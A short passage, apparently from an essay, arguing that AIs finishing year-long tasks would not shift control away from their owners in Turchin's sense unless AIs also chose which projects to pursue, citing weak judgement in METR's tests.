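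Even if AIs could reliably complete year-long tasks, that wouldn't be a transition in Turchin's sense, which requires a new level of control. When an AI does the equivalent of a year's work on a project its owner has chosen, the owner is still in control. That would change if AIs also decided which projects to pursue, but this requires the kind of judgement they were weakest at in METR's new tests.
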